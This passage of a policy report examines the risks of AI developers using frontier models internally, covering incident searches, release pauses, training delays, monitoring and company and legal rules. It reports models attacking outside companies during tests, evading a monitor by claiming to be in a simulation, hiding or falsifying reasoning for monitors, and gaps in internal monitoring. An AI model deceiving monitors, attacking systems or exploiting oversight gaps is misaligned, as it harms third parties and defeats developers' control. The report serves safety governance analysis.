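The search has also been uneven. Anthropic eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious as the four. The main sources it lists are its red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses), evaluations and training. This is good evidence that similar attacks were rare in those settings, but little evidence about customers' use. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, which is mildly reassuring. But two of the companies that Claude attacked had not noticed, and an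 attack by a customer's agent could also go unnoticed.

Finally, the incidents provide little evidence about quiet sabotage of safety research, which is central to the case that internal use is more dangerous. Attacks on outside companies usually leave traces on the victims' computers, and the victims may report them, but sabotage of research would have no outside victim. The Hugging Face agents had enough access to disrupt some of OpenAI's research, but OpenAI's account describes them looking for answers to a test.

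### Data that would allow a comparison

The most direct evidence would come from running the same model on the same tasks under different conditions. Testers could compare a typical internal setup with a typical customer setup, then change one thing at a time, such as the safeguards, the permissions or the difficulty of the task. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is a partial result of this kind. Blunt Rochester asked Meta how likely the behaviour would be with standard safeguards in place, which would be another partial result.

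Anthropic has replayed its incidents against different safeguards. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three cases it studied closely, and the checks on autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. These results suggest that the usual customer safeguards would have helped a great deal, but three cases are too few to estimate how often they fail.

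Experiments would still have to assume which tasks people really give the models. Developers could provide data on this by publishing how many hours their agents work internally and for customers, divided by type of task, level of access and safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually well suited to comparing internal and external use. According to iTnews, invited organisations use it for security work without the filters that Anthropic builds into Fable 5. Their sessions should resemble the internal tests much more closely than an ordinary customer's would, so a difference in incident rates would be more informative.

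Each developer would also have to search internal and customer activity in the same way. It could add invented incidents to both sets of records to measure how many the search misses. Customers' privacy would make their activity harder to search, although a company could search a random sample or let an independent body do the search. Reports should also include near misses, which are valuable because they are more common than successful attacks. For example, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that models had used several misconfigured test environments without compromising anything outside them.

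The amount of data needed can be large. If a search finds no incidents in n comparable tasks, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n

A developer would therefore need about three million comparable customer tasks without an incident to conclude that the rate was below one in a million. If its search detected only half of all incidents, it would need six million. Large developers may well have that many agent sessions, but AISI's 122 runs are far too few to support such a conclusion.

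## Whether withholding a model makes it safer

Developers now have to decide what to do with models stronger than any they sell. A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release can still use it internally. Withholding a model makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Model 2

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. Axios reported that the company was already using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic considered it noticeably better for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

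Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of models it does not intend to release, including Model 2. It did not present withholding Model 2 as a safety decision. thezvi suggests that the model might also be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors move faster. Model 2 is therefore a better example of how heavily a company can use an unreleased model than of a company withholding one for safety.

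Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, a test of research work in which models look for the causes of technical problems that Anthropic has already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, but the test probably exaggerates Model 2's lead because it leaves out problems that Mythos Preview reliably solves. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

### Doubts among staff

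In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors.

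Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some thought companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic considers itself responsible for a model from training onwards, including for how its own staff use it. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

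The accounts in Mills' article are good evidence that some staff are worried, but weaker evidence of how the models behaved, because the sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot examine the tests.

Withholding a model is a sensible response if staff doubt the filters that stop customers from making weapons. It is less suited to doubts about whether anyone can contain the model, because the model keeps running inside the developer, where it probably has the broadest access. Hidden reasoning would increase this risk, because Anthropic's internal monitors rely heavily on reading what a model writes as it works.

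### What withholding changes

| Threat or effect | If the developer withholds the model | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Falls, until similar models are available elsewhere | Evidence that people try to misuse released models |
| Loss of control in customers' systems | Falls, because the model runs in fewer settings | Mostly argument; the known cases are minor |
| Theft, and misuse by insiders | Remains | Mostly argument |
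| Attacks on outsiders during tests | Remain | Evidence from the incidents of 2026 |
| Sabotage and rogue deployment | Remain | Simulations and METR's assessment, but no known catastrophe |
| Automated research | Continues, perhaps faster | Evidence that it continues; argument that it could speed up |
| Concentration of power | May increase | Argument |
| Outside testing | Stops, unless the developer arranges it | Evidence from METR's reviews, which depended on Anthropic's cooperation |

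Reduced misuse is the best-supported benefit of withholding a model, although nobody has measured it directly. Nearly all the misuse that Anthropic described in 2026 involved its more widely available models. But the protection lasts only until somebody releases a similar model, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. Withholding also doesn't prevent misuse by people who already have special access, such as the contractors in The Next Web's report on Anthropic's missing biological weapons filters.

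Withholding a model removes only the loss-of-control risk that comes from external use. That would be half the total risk if internal and external use were equally risky, as Meta suggests they may be, but only a tenth if internal use carried nine-tenths of it. The nine-tenths figure is hypothetical, but Anthropic's view is closer to it than to an equal split.

The reduction could also be smaller than this simple division suggests. The developer could use chips that would have served customers to run more research agents, and thieves would have more reason to steal a model they could not buy. But a company that gave up sales might have less money for chips. These are arguments about incentives, and there is little evidence yet about which effect is largest.

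In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Anthropic intends the pause to last until its filters against misuse improve, so the pause is aimed at misuse by outsiders and does not restrict what staff can do with a model.

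### Three alternatives

A developer can also delay a model's training or its first internal use, or use the model internally under tighter limits.

| Choice | Misuse by outsiders | Sabotage and rogue deployment | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from release | Much lower | Unchanged | Unchanged or faster |
| Delay training | Later, and lower if safeguards improve meanwhile | Later, and lower if alignment improves meanwhile | Slightly slower |
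| Delay internal use | Little changed | Later | Slower |
| Limit internal use | Little changed | Lower if the limits hold | Slower if the limits cover research |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the release pause along with two measures that affect the company's internal work. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks.

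### Delaying training

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety or security incident prompted the delay.

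Better security would make theft less likely, and better alignment would reduce the risk of losing control of the model inside the company and after release. The training delay therefore addresses more threats than the release pause does. Constantin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

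The delay itself may postpone danger very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Staff and agents can keep looking for better training methods to use in the January run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case Anthropic would lose even less time, though a second commenter thought someone inside the company would expose such a pretence.

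The number of days is uncertain because the group's forecasts have changed a great deal. Its most bullish member previously gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected such AI in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even so, the real postponement would approach six weeks only if the estimate were more than ten times too low.

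The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone those capabilities.

### Delaying internal use

Under Amodei's other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI development. Amodei would like companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

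The wait addresses automated research. It gives staff time to study a new model before it helps to build its successor, and it slows the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. But research continues with the previous model, so a 14-day wait costs less than 14 days of progress:

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

If the new model would make research 10% faster (a speed-up of 1.1), the wait delays research by about 1.3 days. If it would make research twice as fast, the delay is seven days. These speed-ups are invented for illustration. The delay would be longer if each model accelerated research more, and the delays add up over successive models.

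Lifland used the AI Futures model to estimate the total effect of such waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Wait for each new model | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
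| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could make a series of smaller improvements without waiting, depending on how it defined an advance.

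By these estimates, a 14-day wait repeated for every model would do more to slow dangerous capabilities than the six-week training delay. Gould and Bostock point out that it would still fall far short of the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

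Lifland thinks even the longer wait is too short. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of several years by the US alone would use up that lead. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very powerful AI safely, which cannot be determined from the model of research speed.

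The 14-day rule also leaves most internal threats in place during the wait. Under Amodei's wording, staff could give the new model other work straight away, including safety research, where sabotage might do the most damage. Delaying all internal use would prevent this, but it would postpone the evidence from watching the model do real work.

### Limiting what a model may do inside

Developers can gather some of that evidence at lower risk by restricting a model's first tasks. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before internal use and initially deployed it only where controls were better. This limits the damage from sabotage or an attempted rogue deployment while staff learn how the model behaves. thezvi objects that the review was much shorter than a pre-release review, even though internal use might be more dangerous.

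Once a company widens access, it depends more on monitoring. Anthropic had two main monitors for internal use in the period covered by its August report. One read the output of the most common agent tools when a model used extended reasoning. The other also read the prompts, but covered only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. A model that understood the system well enough could in principle predict some of the gaps, and there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's most important weaknesses, neither mentioned these.

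A second filtering stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. This may be acceptable if its misses are random and a misbehaving model acts many times, because staff would probably catch the model eventually. It is much less reassuring if the model needs to succeed only once or can learn what the filter tends to miss.

Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal work by frontier agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes keeping some high-risk training environments paused until staff can review them, and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These measures address sabotage, rogue deployment and attacks during training more directly than withholding a model does, and they allow useful work to continue. But their effectiveness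 is limited by how well the company knows where its agents are running and what they can access.

A company could also limit how much research its agents do in total. Lifland thinks capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research is more promising than blocking a model only when its safety lags behind its capabilities. A cap would slow automated research even if no single model looked dangerous, and it would not depend on catching a model that hides its aims. But it would do little to stop a small act of sabotage, which might need hardly any computing power.

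## What company rules and laws require for internal use

Amodei's 14-day wait is a promise that Anthropic can withdraw. Most other limits on internal use also come from developers' own policies, although California, New York and the European Union have added some legal duties. The rules differ most in when a company has to check a model.

### When to check a model

A developer that worries mainly about misuse by outsiders can assess a model just before release, because few people can use it until then and testers can examine the finished version with the safeguards customers will face. But if, as Meta suggests, loss of control is about as likely during internal use as after release, the company needs to check the model before staff start using it. If the model could do harm during training or testing, somebody also has to check it before training continues.

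Even a check on the model before staff used it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during the kind of test that companies run to prepare for such checks.

Earlier checks rest on less evidence, since a model may gain new abilities in the next month of training. Even a finished model can surprise its developer during internal use, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. So a company that checks a model before staff use it still needs to monitor it closely afterwards.

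### What four companies promise

| Company and date of rules | When internal use leads to an assessment | Internal risks covered | Who decides | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | "Regularly", with no fixed interval | Catastrophic risks in general | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | A summary for authorities "as appropriate"; public reports only on released models |
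| Anthropic, July 2026 | When an internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A public report every three to six months, with redactions |
| OpenAI, May to November 2026 | Before a model moves from research to staff use | Mainly misalignment and evasion of oversight | Company leadership, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group | Reports when a model launches |
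| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Before large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds | Automated AI research | Internal governance bodies | Reports on released models |

Meta counts internal use as a type of deployment, so its rule that a "high" risk model needs safeguards before deployment should also cover use by staff. But Meta adds that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment. It promises a public preparedness report only for a closed or open release. For internal use, it plans a separate risk report based on monitoring and on evaluations designed for internal threats. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for this report, and Meta will provide faster updates if relevant abilities improve at an unprecedented rate.

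If Meta's view of the risk is right, the public has a similar interest in both assessments, but Meta promises to publish only one. Meta will include evidence from internal use in a later preparedness report, but only if it releases the model. Meta has since renamed its rules, so some of these details may have changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to covering models used only internally. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, requires a company-wide Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports, including at least any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within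 30 days.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier, which may be well after staff start using it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began. The current rule would have guaranteed a public analysis by then only if Anthropic had made its decision within the first 12 days. Anthropic reviewed that model before wide staff use, but the reporting rule doesn't itself require such a review. It does require each Risk Report to discuss whether past decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

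Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors would create similar risks anyway. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version. An outside review is required only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information, although the trust can request a review at any time.

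GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy used to commit Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include controls that would stop malicious insiders, even the chief executive, from using a model that can automate research to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unless its competitors do or it has a clear lead.

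OpenAI has spread its rules over several documents. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework applies to released models. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It divides loss of control into three tiers of capability. In the middle tier, a model can evade several kinds of monitoring and hide flaws in software that survive expert review. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself.

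OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The paper acknowledges that making these documents as rigorous as aviation's is still an aspiration. In November, OpenAI announced the review that a model must now pass before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out isolation from the internet during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protection against misuse after release.

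On paper, OpenAI therefore provides for a check at all three moments. Outsiders know less about who could stop a model from going into internal use. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the company's Safety and Security Committee, part of its nonprofit foundation, can halt releases, and its chair testified that the committee had formally asked for two release delays. Those requests don't show whether the committee has ever held back a model from staff.

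Google DeepMind extended its reviews to some internal use in the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. A model that reaches the framework's thresholds for accelerating or automating AI research needs a safety case before large-scale internal deployment. For misuse risks, the company requires this review before an external launch. The timing of each review closely matches the threat it addresses, but a model just below the research thresholds could still misbehave inside the company.

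The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, before most of these versions appeared. None got better than a D for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Companies have written more about loss of control since then.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared both laws with EU and proposed federal rules and found the two state laws the most explicit about internal use.

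Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so using a model internally doesn't require a public transparency report. They regulate internal use through separate duties for large frontier developers:

- The company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- It must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
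- It must send the state confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months.
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it must state whether the incident involved internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how often staff use a model, how many other systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its work. The roughly 30,000 agents running inside Anthropic would be extensive use under any of these readings. A new model that 20 researchers try for a week might not qualify, even if it could copy its weights out of the company on the first day.

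The laws also let developers decide much of what they are required to do. A developer must follow its published framework, but it writes that framework itself and decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. If it weakens the framework, its legal duties may weaken too.

California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under California's law, SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so California could have required a report only if the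 agents' conduct met this second definition, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did.

New York will require large developers to register with the state and renew their registration every two years, while California has no register. Regulators can use a register to see which companies to watch, but not what models those companies run. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns, and it requires their companies to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's law.

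### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. Whether those duties cover a model that only its developer uses depends on how regulators and courts interpret the Act.

The EU AI Act arguably applies to models that a developer uses internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", and a company usually has to build a model into such a system, with tools and connections, before staff can do much with it. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that introduce a European law) says that regulators should treat a model as "placed on the market" once its provider has put it into service in this way.

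However, recitals guide how a law is read but don't create duties, and the Act's main scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper think the research exemption would not cover agents that help build a company's commercial products, because that work is aimed at a product. This seems the better reading, but nobody had tested these boundaries when Kwon and Casper wrote.

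A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to assessing the most serious risks throughout a model's life and to reporting serious incidents even if they never release the model. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

Experts also disagree about what a company must submit for an internal model. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes, because the detailed model report is due only when a company places the model on the market. This seems inconsistent with their argument about the recital, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Maheshwari and colleagues take the broader view that the EU code,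 like the two state laws, requires reports on the risks of internal use.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Internal use covered | Yes, with more duties if it is "extensive" | The same | Probably, once the model is part of a system in service |
| Regulators receive | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries and a registration | A safety framework, and possibly a detailed report |
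| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Reports throughout a model's life |
| Main dispute | Meaning of "extensively" | Meaning of "extensively" | Whether an internal model is "on the market" |

### Proposals before Congress

No federal law requires American developers to have a model checked before staff use it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could ignore the bill for years without facing this ban if it kept its model internal. Officials would also need to know the model existed before they could ask for it.

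*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes newer proposals that go further. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most in companies' internal work, by placing government evaluators in their offices and letting the government limit how fast a model's abilities grow. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but this check would come too late for internal use.

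None of these bills is law, and Congress would have to start again on any it does not pass before the new session in January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to take effect. At the current pace of progress, companies would have replaced today's models several times by then.

### Models that change between reports

A company that releases a model has to give customers a fairly stable version, so the release is a natural time to assess it. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model every week, connect it to new tools and make separate variants for different teams. Kwon and Casper argue that rules tied to a single moment of deployment work badly for internal models, because a model may go from being an experiment to being used every day without anybody deciding to deploy it.

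Small changes can also add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose engineers make a model 2% more capable each week, and the company reassesses it only if it is more than 10% better than the previous week's version. After 13 weeks, the model would be about 29% better without having been reassessed. If the company instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, it would need a new assessment after five weeks. Meta's rules have a similar weakness, because a model keeps its risk rating after minor retraining or the addition of new tools if Meta does not consider the change material.

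In April 2026, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a standard for internal-use reports, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU with a single document. Whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. The report covers misbehaviour by AI systems and threats from insiders. For each, the company assesses means, motive and opportunity, much as METR did in its study of four developers. Companies can usually limit the report to their most capable or riskiest model, and send most of the information about insider threats only to regulators.

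A common format would help regulators compare companies and notice missing information, but they would still rely on what each company told them. Neither state law requires a developer to hand over the test results behind its summaries or gives the state an independent way to check them.

Outside assessors could do some of that checking. OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI could end the programme, since no law requires it.

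### The case against wider duties

Developers train many experimental models that they never release, and fully assessing each one would take staff away from other work, including safety research. Some safety research also depends on dangerous models, such as those that researchers deliberately misalign to see whether a test can detect them. If every such model needed approval, companies might run fewer of these experiments.

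Kwon and Casper reply that companies already do this kind of risk management before release, and that a comparable internal model should have to meet the same requirements. Their argument is persuasive for models that will eventually be released, because the company mostly has to do the same work earlier, but for models that stay internal, the work is new. Requiring detailed reports only for the riskiest model, as Maheshwari and colleagues suggest, would avoid most of this extra work. Lawmakers could also exempt small experiments on isolated computers.

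Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because an honest report on internal use would describe a company's most valuable model and the gaps in its monitoring. Competitors, thieves and foreign governments would all want that information, and a model could learn about the gaps if the report ended up in its training data. Regulators in other industries handle comparable secrets. US nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before they begin testing. But an AI regulator that collected such reports from every developer would become a target for spies, so it would need very good security before it asked for the most sensitive details.

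Critics can also object that nobody knows where to set the threshold. A legal limit based on the computing power used to run a model would be fairly easy to verify, but it would treat 1,000 agents sorting invoices the same as 1,000 agents editing training data. A rule based on the agents' tasks would target the danger better, but a regulator would have to trust the company's description of those tasks. Lawmakers could combine the two. A computing limit would determine which companies must report, and a list of sensitive tasks, such as training successor models or changing monitoring code, would determine which models need a full assessment.

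Any of these duties would need a penalty that matters to a company with an internal model. Kwon and Casper list several, including fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators, and a ban on releases until the company complies. A release ban would do little about a model that stays internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2, unless it also covered the company's other products. If internal use is left largely unregulated and the strictest duties apply only at release, a company with a risky model can avoid those duties by keeping it for its own staff and agents.
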